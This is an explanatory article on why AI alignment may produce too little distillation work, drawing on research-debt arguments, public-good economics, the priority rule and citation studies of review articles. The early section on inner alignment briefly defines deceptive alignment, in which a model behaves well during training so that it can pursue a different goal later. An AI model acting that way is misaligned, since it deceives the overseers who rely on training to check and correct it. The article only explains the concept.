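# Incentives and Credit for Distillation Work in AI Alignment

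## What distillation is and how it could be undervalued

In AI alignment, distillation means explaining, reviewing or synthesising existing research so that other people can understand and use it. A distiller is someone whose main contribution is this work. It ranges from a blog post about a single theorem to a review article (usually called a survey in machine learning) that organises hundreds of papers. Many people in alignment think their field produces too little distillation, and they tend to blame the rewards, which they say favour new results in careers, citations, conferences and funding.

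AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals that their designers and users intend. One of its best-known technical papers, *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), is long and dense. In 2020, a contributor to LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much alignment discussion, wrote an unofficial plain account of it for readers who had given up on the original. That account, *Inner Alignment*, is subtitled "Explain like I'm 12 Edition" and uses a maze as its main example. Suppose a training process searches through many possible programs for one that solves mazes quickly. In every training maze, the shortest route runs through a string of red doors, and the exit is also a red door. A program that always heads for the next red door will beat a program that looks for the exit, because it wastes less time on dead ends. The programmer sees only good scores, but the winning program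 does badly in a maze without red doors because it only ever looked for red doors. The inner alignment problem is how to make a trained program pursue the same goal that training scored it on.

The post contains no new result, and its author concedes that the maze is contrived. The author also refers readers to the original for deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well in training so that it can pursue a different goal later, because omitting technical detail does the most damage there. Most distillation similarly gives up some technical detail to make an idea easier to understand.

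Machine-learning engineers also use "distillation" for the unrelated practice of training a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a large "teacher", so that the small one can run on a laptop or phone. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) illustrates this with a picture of a dog. The large model gives "dog" a probability of 0.9, "wolf" 0.06 and "fox" 0.02, and the small model learns to reproduce all of these numbers, which carry more information than the answer "dog" alone. From here on, distillation means the human activity. The metaphor is a little off, since distilling a liquid concentrates it, while a good explanation of a terse proof is usually longer than the proof.

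The alignment literature is unusual for a technical field in who writes it and where it appears. AI companies and non-profits, more than universities, increasingly do the research, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI news site Transformer. They and some independent researchers publish in conference papers, preprints, company blogs, LessWrong and the more specialised AI Alignment Forum. A team compiled Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* by going through preprints on alignment, every Alignment Forum post and a year of Twitter. They ended with about 800 links, up from about 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023. Some of that rise came from a more thorough search, as the field itself is growing by around 20% a year, according to the review's *Methodology* page. The team spent only about two hours on each entry but still warned readers that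 the review was too long to read. The review is itself a distillation, and Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, paid for it.

### Research debt

When nobody does this work, a field builds up what is usually called research debt, a term from Olah and Carter's 2017 essay *Research Debt*. The essay appeared in Distill, an online journal that Olah helped found and that went on hiatus in 2021. The term echoes technical debt, which programmers take on when they write code that saves time now but creates work later. Research debt is the accumulated burden of ideas that somebody published but nobody explained or digested well. It includes poor explanations, half-formed ideas, clumsy notation that a field got stuck with because it came first, and the noise of too many papers. Olah and Carter also point out that a few insiders often hold a much better version of an idea than the public one,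 and never write it down because no journal would take it.

Their argument for caring about this is arithmetical. If N researchers all want to follow one another's work, and each spends effort a on writing up their own ideas and effort b on understanding each of the others, then each spends roughly a + bN in total. The writing term stays fixed as the field grows, but the reading term grows with it, until people give up on following everyone and retreat into narrower specialities. More effort on a can lower b, which saves time overall if the group is large enough. For example, if ten extra hours of writing per person saved half an hour on each colleague's work, each person would save about twenty-five hours of reading in a group of fifty, but less than five in a group of ten.

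The case for distillation depends heavily on how many people would otherwise struggle through the original. Olah and Carter used Olah's blog as an example. Its average post had more than 100,000 readers, so saving each of them one second saves over a day of human time. Few alignment posts can expect that many readers. Distilling an alignment theory that only a few dozen people want to follow is much closer to the break-even point, unless one of them needs it for something important. Such cases are fairly common. *Distillation and research debt*, a post on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, gives the example of research on how to stop a disease spreading, which may be useless until the people who write the policy understand it.

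Olah and Carter considered three explanations for why so few researchers distil, and mainly blamed a lack of support. For an established researcher, it isn't worth diverting energy from the pursuit of results. Many people would like to distil full time, but they have no career path, nowhere to learn, and few examples or role models. The underlying problem is that colleagues do not see the work as a real research contribution. Olah had himself benefited from a kind of informal support for distillers, but he called it unreliable, poorly advertised, and hard to build a career on. A more cynical explanation is that researchers want their work to be obscure, whether to make it look difficult, to hide a dull or irreproducible result, or to keep competitors from catching up. Olah and Carter accepted that such motives exist but did not think them the main factor, because most good researchers they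 knew did not seem moved by them. They also did not think that researchers dislike explaining.

The remedy depends on which of these answers is right. If researchers are rewarded for obscurity, hiring distillers leaves the original authors with the same incentive to be obscure. If clarity merely goes unrewarded, rewarding it with money or standing should produce more of it. Olah and Carter based the second view on their own experience, and they acknowledged that other fields might differ or that they might not be cynical enough. Their experience may also be unrepresentative, since a famous explainer probably hears from an unusual number of people who want to become explainers.

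### The call for distillers

Five years later, in April 2022, John Wentworth made a similar argument about alignment in a LessWrong post, *Call For Distillers*. He wrote that many technical alignment researchers are bad to mediocre at explaining their ideas clearly, and that even the good ones have to spend time on it. His example was his own work on abstraction, the question of which summaries of a complicated system keep the information that matters. He had the rough mathematics for one result about two months before he published it, and spent those months on the explanation. He did not think the explanation was very good, and he still had no post that made clear why the result was interesting.

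Wentworth's remedy was division of labour, and he described two jobs. An independent distiller works alone on research that others have published, explaining the motivation, inventing new examples, identifying an argument's central intuition, and showing how that intuition relates to the intended use. Wentworth's example was Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about alignment arguments, though Wentworth had a more technical audience in mind. An adjunct distiller works with one researcher or a small team and regularly writes up what they are thinking and why. This saves the researchers time and helps outsiders follow the work, and a good example at the right moment may speed up the research itself. Wentworth's example was Mark Xu, who had written up some of the thinking of two prominent alignment researchers, Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano. Wentworth believed Xu did this on the way to becoming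 a researcher himself.

Wentworth expected an adjunct's main difficulty to be finding a team to work with, and an independent distiller's to be skill, above all in coming up with fresh examples and finding the core story in a piece of mathematics. Both need to write and draw clearly, and both must do most of the work of closing the communication gap between researcher and reader. An adjunct must also write decent things quickly, without perfectionism. Wentworth mostly didn't address whether the originator of an idea should do this work instead.

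Wentworth's diagnosis differs from Olah and Carter's, although people often cite the two essays together. He thought the field needed distillers, and perhaps even had money for them, but lacked applicants. He did not complain that distillers go unrecognised. He thought getting started was fairly straightforward, since a distiller can choose some research, write it up, and show the results to a grant-maker such as the Long-Term Future Fund.

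### Three claims, and a rival explanation

The complaint that alignment undervalues distillation combines three claims. The first is that the field produces too little distillation, so an extra month spent explaining existing research would do more good than an extra month of new research. The second is that people who write good explanations get less money, credit or job security than the usefulness of their work warrants. The third is that the low reward causes the low quantity.

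Any of these claims could be true without the others. Newcomers often write distillations to learn a subject or show what they can do, so a field might reward its explainers poorly and still have plenty of explanations. Or funders might offer generous grants and find nobody able to use them. The causal claim also needs a mechanism, and a commenter on *Another call for EA distillers*, an August 2022 post that extended Wentworth's idea to effective altruism as a whole, proposed one. The commenter wrote that good distilling takes much the same skills as good research, so most people who could do it well become researchers instead, for reasons such as status and impact. A reply objected that the skills overlap only partly, with distillers stronger at communication and simplification and researchers at creativity and depth. If able people choose research for its status, that is a failure of reward,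 but if they choose it because they think it does more good, they may be right, and then there is no shortage to explain.

The main rival explanation is that good distillation is scarce because it is hard, not because it is poorly rewarded. Olah and Carter had partly made this point, since they held that a good explanation often transforms the idea. That can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery, so a field cannot hand the job to less skilled people. In *How to get people to produce more great exposition*, posted in May 2022, a LessWrong contributor used the difficulty of explaining to challenge the new enthusiasm for distillers. The contributor argued that explaining depends heavily on taste, that almost nobody can do it reliably, and that it is difficult to learn alone, so encouragement and money will mostly produce mediocre explanations. The contributor compared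 explaining to writing mathematical proofs, which bright school pupils do terribly until a university course reliably teaches them to do it well. No such course exists for explanation.

Wentworth replied that he broadly agreed, and that his own post had missed the primary bottleneck. But he argued that even if great explainers are few, funders can still do well by finding them, and that they should be unusually easy to find because their work is public and a reader can tell whether it helped. Another commenter wrote that "Distillation is just plain hard" and that most of the distillations on the site, including many of the commenter's own, had taught their writers something but been useless to nearly everyone else. A later reviewer of *Call For Distillers*, looking back on the wave of projects around it, found some of the results great and many "kinda meh", and had come to flinch at the word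 "distillation" in a title. The reviewer noted that the field had mostly responded with contests and training exercises, which produce distillations but don't automatically produce the dedicated distillers Wentworth had asked for.

These are impressions from a handful of experienced readers, and nobody in the exchange counted anything. They fit the rival view better than a simple explanation based on pay, because attention and some money arrived but, by these accounts, quality mostly did not improve. But the rival side's best worked example suggests that weak incentives do matter. *Exposition as science*, a sequel by the same contributor, describes an attempt to write the best possible solutions manual for Terence Tao's undergraduate textbook *Analysis I*. The improvements included a page for each exercise that a search engine could find, a comments section, several proofs where several exist,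 and a note on how one might think of the solution. The contributor said that none of these was difficult to devise or carry out, yet other manuals lacked them, and concluded that people "don't really care" to make very good ones. One would expect this neglect where nobody gains much by doing better.

Other parts of the same post concern gaps in know-how. The contributor observed that most mathematics textbooks give only obvious examples of a new concept, when a learner also needs surprising examples, surprising non-examples and obvious non-examples. For prime numbers, the obvious example might be 7, the surprising example 2, the surprising non-example 91 and the obvious non-example 10. The contributor suspected that most authors do not have these four categories in mind. If so, paying them more would not lead them to include the missing examples.

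Difficulty and low reward may also be less separate than the argument suggests. Olah and Carter listed places to learn among the things distillers lack, and people seldom build courses for a craft that leads to no job. If pay is the obstacle, new prizes and grants should bring out good explanations within a year or two, whereas if skill is the obstacle, they should bring out many weak ones. Over a decade this difference should shrink, because steady pay would give people a reason to acquire the skill. A disappointing contest is therefore evidence against a quick fix, but much weaker evidence about what secure careers in distillation would produce.

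## Why theory predicts too few explanations

Economists argue that people produce too few public goods, which many can use at once and which are hard to withhold from those who don't pay. The same argument applies to explanations of research. The person who writes one does all the work, while most of the benefit goes to readers who give nothing in return. An author who considers only their own effort and reward will therefore leave many worthwhile explanations unwritten.

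Dalrymple (2003), in *Scientific Knowledge as a Global Public Good*, calls pure scientific knowledge a classic public good. Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996), in *On Institutions That Produce and Disseminate Knowledge*, agree that any number of people can use a theorem without using it up, but note that patents, copyright and secrecy can still keep people away from knowledge. Explanations also differ in whether people can be kept from using them. A free blog post is fully a public good, but a textbook's author can use copyright to charge for it.

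### A worked example

Olah and Carter express effort as a + bN, where a is the effort of writing up one's own ideas and b is the effort of understanding one colleague's. In a group of N researchers, each chooses a, but b depends on how carefully the colleagues write. An extra hour of writing therefore leaves the writer's own reading load unchanged. If it saves each colleague s hours, the group gains whenever s(N − 1) is more than 1, but the writer gains only if somebody repays the favour. Each researcher therefore does best by writing carelessly, even though everyone would be better off if they all wrote more carefully.

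In an invented example, an explanation would take 80 hours to write and save 200 readers 3 hours each, for a net saving of 520 hours. A new result requiring the same effort would earn its author credit worth 80 hours of their time, while the explanation would earn a fifth as much, worth 16 hours. A self-interested author would therefore do the research, because writing the explanation would leave them 64 hours worse off than the new result would.

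Tipping the choice would take an incentive worth 64 hours. Colleagues could give the explanation five times as much credit, a funder could pay 64 hours' wages, or they could do some of each. If colleagues doubled the credit, the funder would need to pay for 48 hours. The readers could also provide the incentive themselves, since 64 hours divided among 200 people is about 19 minutes each, and each would get three hours in return. But each reader does better to let the others contribute and then read the explanation anyway, which economists call free riding. Readers also can't easily tell what an explanation is worth before reading it. Barba Navaretti and colleagues describe this problem for information of all kinds, where a buyer who has seen enough to judge the information already has it.

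If an explanation takes 80 hours and saves each reader three, it saves more time than it takes once it has 27 readers. If credit grows in proportion to readership, the author needs 1,000 readers to earn enough credit to justify the work. Any explanation with an audience between those two numbers is worth writing but goes unwritten. If credit does not grow with readership, for example because an employer only counts publications, no audience is large enough to justify the work for the author. The assumed fifth may be too low for some kinds of explanation, such as review articles that attract many citations.

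Quality matters at least as much. An explanation that saves each of the 200 readers half an hour saves 100 hours in total, which barely justifies the author's 80 hours of writing. One that saves each reader a quarter of an hour saves only 50 hours, less than it took to write. If readers spend an hour on a confusing explanation and then have to read the original anyway, it wastes 200 hours of their time as well as the author's 80. A flat payment per explanation could therefore attract many explanations that take more time than they save. The author also has little reason to revise. If 40 more hours of revision would save each reader another half hour, readers would gain 100 hours, but the author's credit may not change. The model therefore predicts that explanations will be too rough as well as too few.

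This calculation has two gaps. It compares the explanation with the hours spent writing it, but the author could have produced a new result instead, which might be worth far more than 520 hours to the field. And a reader saves three hours only if they would otherwise have read the original. Someone who would have given up gains understanding instead, which could be worth more or less than three hours.

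### The priority rule

The example assumed that an explanation earns much less credit than a discovery. The usual reason for expecting this is the priority rule, the norm that credit for a finding goes to whoever reports it first. *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* (Rubin and Schneider, 2021) traces the idea to the sociologist Robert Merton, who in 1957 tried to explain why otherwise reserved scientists fight so bitterly over who was first. He argued that they regard a discovery as the property of the person who made it, and that their rewards for it are prizes, membership of academies and having things named after them. The philosopher Michael Strevens later stated the rule in two parts. Scientists get rewards only for what they achieve, regardless of effort or talent, and only the first discovery of something counts as an achievement.

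The rule solves some problems. According to AcaWiki's *Toward a new economics of science*, a summary of a 1994 paper by the economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David, scientific work is very costly for outsiders to monitor, and researchers can keep what they learn to themselves. A funder who paid for effort alone would encourage slacking. A race gives scientists a reason to work, and they can win it only by making their findings public. Most scientists also draw a salary, so they still have an income if they lose a race.

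The rule may also spread researchers across different approaches. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, which is more promising, or guess and build models. If every chemist uses crystallography, the community fails whenever that method does. Chemists who want a prize, however, have a reason to spread out. Kitcher assumes that everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of the prize, so each chemist's chance is the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it. Once crystallography is crowded, some chemists can improve their chances by switching to model building.

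In Kitcher's model, a method with n workers has a p(1 − e^(−kn)) chance of success, where p is the highest chance the method could reach and k sets how quickly extra workers raise the chance towards p. Suppose there are 90 chemists, p is 60% for crystallography and 30% for model-building, k is 0.1, and the two methods cannot both succeed. If everyone uses crystallography, the community's chance of success is 60%. Chemists who seek the prize settle at roughly 60 on crystallography and 30 on model-building, which raises the chance to about 88%. The best possible split gives about 89%. *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (Strevens, 2003) builds on this idea and defends the priority rule as a way of allocating resources among research programmes for society's benefit.

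Every chemist in Kitcher's model searches for the molecule, and none writes explanations. Suppose there are only 20 chemists. If all of them seek the prize, they split 18 to 2 between the methods and have a joint chance of success of about 56%. If one of them instead stopped searching and wrote a manual that made both methods easier to use, doubling k, the remaining 19 would split 15 to 4 and have about a 74% chance. But the manual's author would give up a nearly 3% chance at the prize and get nothing in return. The prize that spreads chemists sensibly between the methods therefore also discourages them from helping each other use either one.

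These benefits of the priority rule are disputed. According to the project page *Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosophers Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon argue that slightly weakening two key assumptions in Kitcher's and Strevens's models produces qualitatively different behaviour. They conclude that the models cannot show that the rule ensures the best division of labour. If they are right, the case for tolerating the rule's side effects is weaker.

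The rule gives nothing for a second, clearer statement because it treats that statement as a repeat. In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) explain that society gains nothing when somebody makes the same discovery again, because people can use knowledge repeatedly without using it up. They add that the winner gets the whole reward because it is often impossible to find out how close the losers were.

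This reasoning works for duplicate discoveries. It works for explanations only if everyone can use a finding as soon as it is published, which means that b in Olah and Carter's expression is close to zero. Barba Navaretti and colleagues begin with a similar assumption, that passing on knowledge costs very little compared with producing it, but concede that this is often untrue. They cite studies in which the cost of transmitting and absorbing the information needed to use a technology in a new setting was an appreciable part of a project's total cost. When b is large, a clearer second statement of a finding adds something the first did not. The priority rule rewards scientists for disclosing their findings, and a paper can disclose a finding while being nearly unreadable.

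The priority rule neglects other useful work besides explanation. Dasgupta and Maskin exempt independent confirmation of a finding from their claim that repeats add nothing. Yet Romero (2017) argues in *Novelty versus Replicability* that the rule systematically discourages replication, which means repeating a study to check its result. Like explanation, replication makes existing results more useful but comes after the original discovery.

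In practice the priority rule is looser than its definition. Hill and Stein's *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2020) used a public database of protein structures to identify the winners and losers of races between teams of structural biologists. The winners received more attention, but the losers still received some. This is only mildly encouraging for explainers, because the losing teams had original work to show. Rubin and Schneider's example of Thomas Schelling is closer to the explainer's situation. Schelling's name is attached to a famous model of residential segregation, although James Sakoda had published a more general version first. One deciding factor seems to have been that Schelling went on to write an accessible book. So a clear account can earn a great deal of credit, though here it did so because people took its author for the discoverer.

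### What an employer learns from a summary

Employers may also prefer new results as evidence of a researcher's ability, regardless of the results' value to readers. An employer or funder cannot observe ability directly and has to infer it from the researcher's work. Economists call this kind of indirect proof signalling. Ryan Hill, of the scooping study, told Kellogg Insight (2025) that a researcher who wants credit that can turn into a university salary needs other people to recognise that they made novel discoveries. The economist Robin Hanson goes further in *The Function of Prizes*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, arguing that the main function of academia is to "validate impressive people", with research progress as a side effect.

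Suppose half of all applicants are very able. In a given year, 40% of the very able applicants and 10% of the others produce a new result. An employer who sees a new result should think it 80% likely that its author is very able. Now suppose that 60% of the very able applicants and 40% of the others could write a decent summary. A summary raises the employer's estimate only from 50% to 60%. The employer also learns less about the applicant's own thinking, since the ideas in a summary belong to someone else.

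On this account the employer is behaving sensibly, and urging people to value explanation more would not change much. Making good explanations easier to tell from ordinary ones would help more. If Olah and Carter are right about how much understanding distillation takes, the best distillation should be strong evidence of ability, but only to an evaluator who can recognise it, which may require knowing the subject well.

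New results may also be weaker evidence than employers think. On his blog Eyes Above The Waves (2018), Robert O'Callahan writes that he and his co-author were in the right place at the right time for one of their papers, and that others would soon have published something similar if they had not. He warns people who hire or fund researchers for a specific problem not to give too much weight to who was first. In the example above, if luck lets 30% of the less able applicants find a new result, a new result raises the employer's estimate only to 57%, slightly less than a summary does.

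### Why people write explanations anyway

Textbooks are plentiful, universities rely on lectures, and popular blogs explain difficult research for free, although these arguments alone imply that almost no explanations would exist. Each survives because something makes up for the missing 64 hours.

Copyright lets textbook authors earn royalties by excluding people who do not pay, so textbooks are not pure public goods. But copyright works best for large audiences. Barba Navaretti and colleagues point out that a work that is easy to copy earns income by reaching ever wider audiences. An introductory calculus book can sell to thousands of students every year, but a guide to one strand of alignment theory might have 200 possible buyers.

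Barba Navaretti and colleagues argue that when an institution treats knowledge as a public good, passing on that knowledge has to be subsidized, either directly or from some other activity. A university provides such a subsidy when it pays its researchers to teach. But it mostly pays them to explain what students need for a degree, which seldom includes recent research.

Bloggers can earn a reputation, and in the worked example this is enough reward once a post has a thousand readers, which Olah's blog far exceeded. Enjoyment also helps, because an author who would happily spend 64 hours explaining something for its own sake needs no other reward. Stephan and Levin (1996) list the love of solving puzzles among scientists' traditional motives, alongside priority and money, but also report the general view that psychological rewards alone do not keep scientists going. This fits the pattern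 of people writing explanations in their spare time and then stopping.

Writers also learn by writing. If the explanation teaches its author something that would otherwise take 50 hours to learn, the shortfall drops from 64 hours to 14. This motive is strongest for newcomers, and it lasts only until the writer understands the subject, which may happen well before the explanation is clear enough for a reader to understand it. That would explain the complaint on LessWrong that most distillations there had taught their writers something but helped almost nobody else.

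The theory needs a narrower prediction than "too few explanations". It should predict plenty of introductory material for large audiences and plenty of notes by learners, but a shortage of careful explanations by experts for a few dozen to a few hundred specialists, an audience too small to bring the author royalties or fame. Much of alignment research has an audience of about that size.

### Telling low reward from difficulty

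The rival view is that good explanations are scarce because they are hard to write. Both views predict a shortage, so counting explanations cannot show which is right, but several other observations could.

The pay of proven explainers is one test of whether good explanations are scarce only because few people can write them. If that were the reason, funders who wanted good explanations would compete for the best explainers, who should then have generous offers and secure jobs. If even the best struggle to make a living from explaining, lack of skill cannot be the whole problem. This test works only if funders can recognise good explanations, since otherwise skilled explainers would go unpaid even if they were rare.

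Comparing shortages across subjects would also help show whether low reward or difficulty is the cause. If low reward is the cause, shortages should be worst in subjects with small audiences, even those that are fairly easy to explain. An easy but neglected subject with 200 interested readers would be evidence for this. If difficulty is the cause, shortages should be worst in the hardest subjects, however many people want to read about them, and a subject with thousands of interested readers but no good introduction would be evidence for that.

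A third test is to look at what experts explain in private. If the better explanations that Olah and Carter attribute to insiders exist in lectures, emails and whiteboard conversations, someone has already done the hard thinking and only the writing remains. If experts cannot explain their ideas even to close colleagues, paying them to publish will not help much.

The most direct evidence would come from following the same writers before and after their rewards change. Skill at explaining changes little in a few weeks, so if people write more or revise more carefully soon after someone starts paying or thanking them, low reward was holding them back. Experiments that give recognition to randomly chosen volunteers come close to this. If only beginners respond, difficulty becomes the more likely explanation, although a small or temporary reward might have been too little to change an expert's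 plans.

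## Citations to review articles

Researchers cite review articles, one kind of explanation, about three times as often as reports of original research, and citations are the easiest form of academic credit to count. The worked example of an unwritten explanation assumed instead that explaining a result earns a fifth as much credit as discovering one. If citations were the only reward, the 80-hour explanation in that example could earn its author credit worth 240 hours instead of 16, and nobody would need to pay them to write it.

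### The citation advantage

Miranda and Garcia-Carpintero (2018), in *Overcitation and overrepresentation of review papers in the most cited papers*, compared citations to reviews and research articles in the 35 largest scientific subject categories of Web of Science, a commercial index of academic journals. These categories hold about 14 million publications from 2000 to 2015. Among papers published in 2000, 2005 and 2010, reviews received on average 2.95 times as many citations as research articles in the same category.

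This ratio probably overstates the advantage of a typical review. Until February 2010, Web of Science automatically counted any paper with more than 100 references as a review, so some research papers are in the wrong group. Papers with many references tend to get more citations whatever their type, and *Citations in Software Engineering* (2019) cites a count of 17 studies that support this. The ratio also compares averages, and a few very highly cited reviews can raise the average for reviews.

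Medians avoid this second problem. Smyth and Cunningham (2025), in *Have we reached the beginning of the end for review papers?*, divided the citations of almost 17 million journal articles from 2000 to 2024 by the average for each article's field and year. The median research paper scored 0.44, and the median systematic review, which finds and assesses studies by a stated method, scored 0.90. The median narrative review scored 0.66, about one and a half times the research paper's score. Narrative reviews are less formal and rely more on the author's judgement, so they are the closest of these types to most alignment distillation.

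The advantage is largest among the most cited papers. In Miranda and Garcia-Carpintero's 35 categories, reviews made up about 4% of publications but 22% of the most cited 1%. Across the whole science index, reviews made up 16% to 18% of the most cited 0.05% and 0.1% of papers published around 1990, and about 40% by the end of the 2000s. Part of this rise occurred because reviews' share of all publications doubled between 1990 and 2015.

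For papers published in 2015, reviews' share of the top groups fell back to 22–26%. Miranda and Garcia-Carpintero attribute this mainly to having counted citations in the summer of 2016, since reviews gather citations slowly. Among papers from 2000, reviews were cited 2.2 times as often as research articles after one year and 3.1 times as often after fifteen. The end of the 100-reference rule probably also contributed to the drop.

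The size of the advantage varies widely between fields, as these six of Miranda and Garcia-Carpintero's categories show.

| Field | Reviews as a share of publications | Citations to a review, relative to a research article | Reviews as a share of the most cited 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical engineering | 0.5% | 6.7 times | 5% |
| Applied physics | 1.2% | 6.4 times | 13% |
| Neuroscience | 6.1% | 2.4 times | 33% |
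| Pharmacology | 10.9% | 2.2 times | 51% |
| Mathematics | 0.1% | 2.1 times | 1% |
| General medicine | 6.5% | 1.3 times | 18% |

Reviews mostly earn more citations each in fields that have fewer of them. Miranda and Garcia-Carpintero suggest that fields such as pharmacology may have too many reviews, or that fields such as electrical engineering may have too few. If electrical engineering does have too few, a lack of citations can't explain the shortage. A review there gets nearly seven times as many citations as a research article, yet only about one publication in 200 is a review. The cause is perhaps the difficulty of writing a good review or the failure of citations to turn into jobs.

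Mathematics is an exception. It has the fewest reviews of the 35 categories, but they have only a modest citation advantage, and more than a fifth of them had no citations. This matters because some of alignment's least distilled work, including Wentworth's on abstraction, is mathematical.

The advantage may also belong to surveys of a literature rather than to explanation in general. SIAM Review, an applied mathematics journal, prints surveys, expository papers and educational papers in separate sections. *A Brief Review of SIAM Review* (2011) found that its surveys typically had more citations than research papers, but its expository papers consistently had fewer than the surveys, and its educational papers seemed to interest few readers. This is only one journal, but the difference is plausible, because authors can cite a survey to acknowledge a whole area of research, while those who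 understood a theorem thanks to a clear explanation will usually still cite its discoverer. An explanation of a single difficult paper, which is what Wentworth mostly had in mind, may therefore get little of the advantage.

### An author's record

Miranda and Garcia-Carpintero also estimated how much writing reviews raises a researcher's average citations per paper. If a fraction R of the researcher's papers are reviews, and each review gets k times as many citations as each of their research articles, the average is 1 + R(k − 1) times what it would be without reviews. When 20% of the papers are reviews, the average is 40% higher if k is 3 and 80% higher in fields where k is 5.

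In Spain, citations to reviews could help a research centre win funding. A 2017 call to fund centres of excellence required a centre's scientific director and at least ten of its other researchers to have more than 1.5 times the world average number of citations in their fields. If reviews get three times as many citations as the average research article (k = 3), a researcher whose own articles are cited only as often as average could reach 1.5 times that average by making a quarter of their papers reviews.

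The formula assumes that anyone who writes a review gets the usual advantage. But well-known researchers are more likely to be invited to write reviews, and their work attracts citations anyway, so some of the advantage may come from the author's name. Miranda and Garcia-Carpintero's figures for seven of their colleagues, all chemists in Madrid, allow a rough check because they compare each person's reviews with the same person's articles. The reviews still collected between 2.7 and 5.4 times as many citations per paper. They were only 4% to 11% of the chemists' output, but leaving them out cut total citations by 15% to 36%. One chemist's h-index, the largest number h for which a person has h papers with at least h citations each, fell from 43 to 34. These are established researchers, though, and a newcomer's survey may not do nearly as well.

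Miranda and Garcia-Carpintero worried about the opposite of what alignment researchers complain about. They feared that young scientists looking for jobs would learn that reviews are rewarded more than research, and proposed leaving reviews out of individual citation totals. A committee that follows this advice, or informally discounts reviews, would give an author little credit for the extra citations a review attracts. Many scientists may think that's fair. Miranda and Garcia-Carpintero mention a 2006 survey in which Norwegian researchers felt that citation counts overstated the value of their own reviews. One possible reason is that citing a review is easier than reading and judging the original studies, so a citation doesn't show that the review helped anyone understand them.

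### The papers that a review covers

A review may draw citations away from the papers it summarises. McMahan and McFarland (2021) tested this in *Creative Destruction*, using 5.9 million articles published between 1990 and 2016 in 1,155 journals. They counted only articles in Annual Reviews journals as reviews. These journals specialise in reviews, and their editors invite recognised experts to write them. This definition is narrow, but it avoids guessing which articles in other journals are reviews.

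Their statistical model predicts a paper's citations in each year after publication, excluding those from Annual Reviews articles. It gives each paper its own curve, since citations typically rise for about five years and then decline. It also accounts for the paper's length, references, subject and journal standing. The model then estimates how far citations depart from the expected curve after an Annual Reviews article cites the paper.

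Papers that get into reviews may differ from other papers in ways that affect their later citations. To allow for this, McMahan and McFarland gave each paper a running score for how reviewable it was, based on how many reviews left it out even though other authors often cited it alongside the reviews' references. A paper with many such omissions resembles the papers that reviews do cover. The estimates were similar in size without the score.

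McMahan and McFarland report two estimates of the citations a paper loses after its first review. Their model estimates that an average paper in the whole population would receive about 11% fewer citations in every later year, while the median loss among papers that were actually reviewed is about 38%. Fewer than one paper in ten ever appeared in an Annual Reviews article. The unreviewed papers contain no information about how a review would have affected them, and McMahan and McFarland warn that they may pull the 11% estimate towards zero. When they simplified the model so that the effect varied between journals but not between individual papers, the average loss was roughly a third, much closer to the 38%. The 38% is therefore the better guide to what happens to a reviewed paper. It is a median, although Times Higher Education's *Literature reviews ‘poach attention’ from original research*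 reported it as an average.

The effect also varies widely around the 38% loss. About 30% of reviewed papers gain citations, although by the model's estimate only about one in eight of these more than doubles its citations. A likely reason for the variation is that reviews direct attention to a few papers that connect a subject's separate parts. McMahan and McFarland mapped which papers later authors cited together, and compared about 6,500 Annual Reviews articles with an equal number of similar articles from other journals. A typical subject began as several tight clusters of papers with a few papers linking them. After the review, authors cited the papers within each cluster together less often, and more of the connections ran through a few central papers, which tended to be those that already linked the clusters. The shift was small. Even a paper that was already very central and linked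 many clusters gained only about a tenth of a standard deviation in centrality over the next seven years.

The study has two weaknesses as evidence that reviews take citations from other papers. First, the model assumes that each paper's citations would otherwise have followed a smooth curve. If experts tend to review a topic just as interest in it peaks, an ordinary decline could look like an effect of the review. Second, the model measures how many citations the original papers lose, but not whether the review gains them. McMahan and McFarland say that later authors typically cite the review instead, but some may stop citing anything for a point that the review has made common knowledge.

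If the effect is real, a good review may help more people understand an originator's work, but in about seven cases out of ten the original paper will receive fewer citations. An originator can avoid some of this loss by writing the review, and Annual Reviews authors cite their own work unusually often. It is much less clear that an independent distiller's blog post would have a similar effect. McMahan and McFarland found that Annual Reviews articles changed their subjects more than similar articles elsewhere did, and suggest that this may be due to the journals' fame or the authors' prestige, neither of which a new distiller has.

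### Surveys in computer science and alignment

These citation studies cover very little of the alignment literature. Machine-learning researchers publish mostly at conferences, but Smyth and Cunningham included only journal articles, and McMahan and McFarland's index did not cover conference proceedings. None of the studies measures citations to posts on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. A distillation that hundreds of alignment researchers read could have no citations in this data.

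The evidence from computer science is thinner. *Citations in Software Engineering* reports that reviews of two kinds of software testing had more citations than the primary studies, both in total and per year. Smyth and Cunningham found that reviews' share of computer science papers has been growing by about 4% to 5% a year, among the fastest rates of the 23 fields they examined. Computer scientists therefore seem willing to write surveys, and they have become more willing since AI models became able to draft them. *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (2025) describes a surge in surveys on arXiv after 2022. It treats an author posting more than three surveys in a month with fewer than two collaborators as a sign of automation. It concludes that even experienced researchers struggle to keep up.

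Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, measured the change by running an AI-text detector on the titles and abstracts of arXiv papers. In computer science, the detector flagged 7% of reviews in 2023 and 43% in 2025. For other papers, the share rose from 3% to 23%. They counted position papers, which argue for a view, as reviews. The detector flagged no papers from 2020 to 2022, before ChatGPT became widely used, so false alarms are probably rare. But people may use AI to write the abstract of a paper they wrote themselves. When Elazar and Antoniak checked full texts, the percentages fell by about half, although reviews still had the higher rate. They also estimated that AI-written research papers outnumber AI-written reviews by almost six to one, because there are so many more research papers overall.

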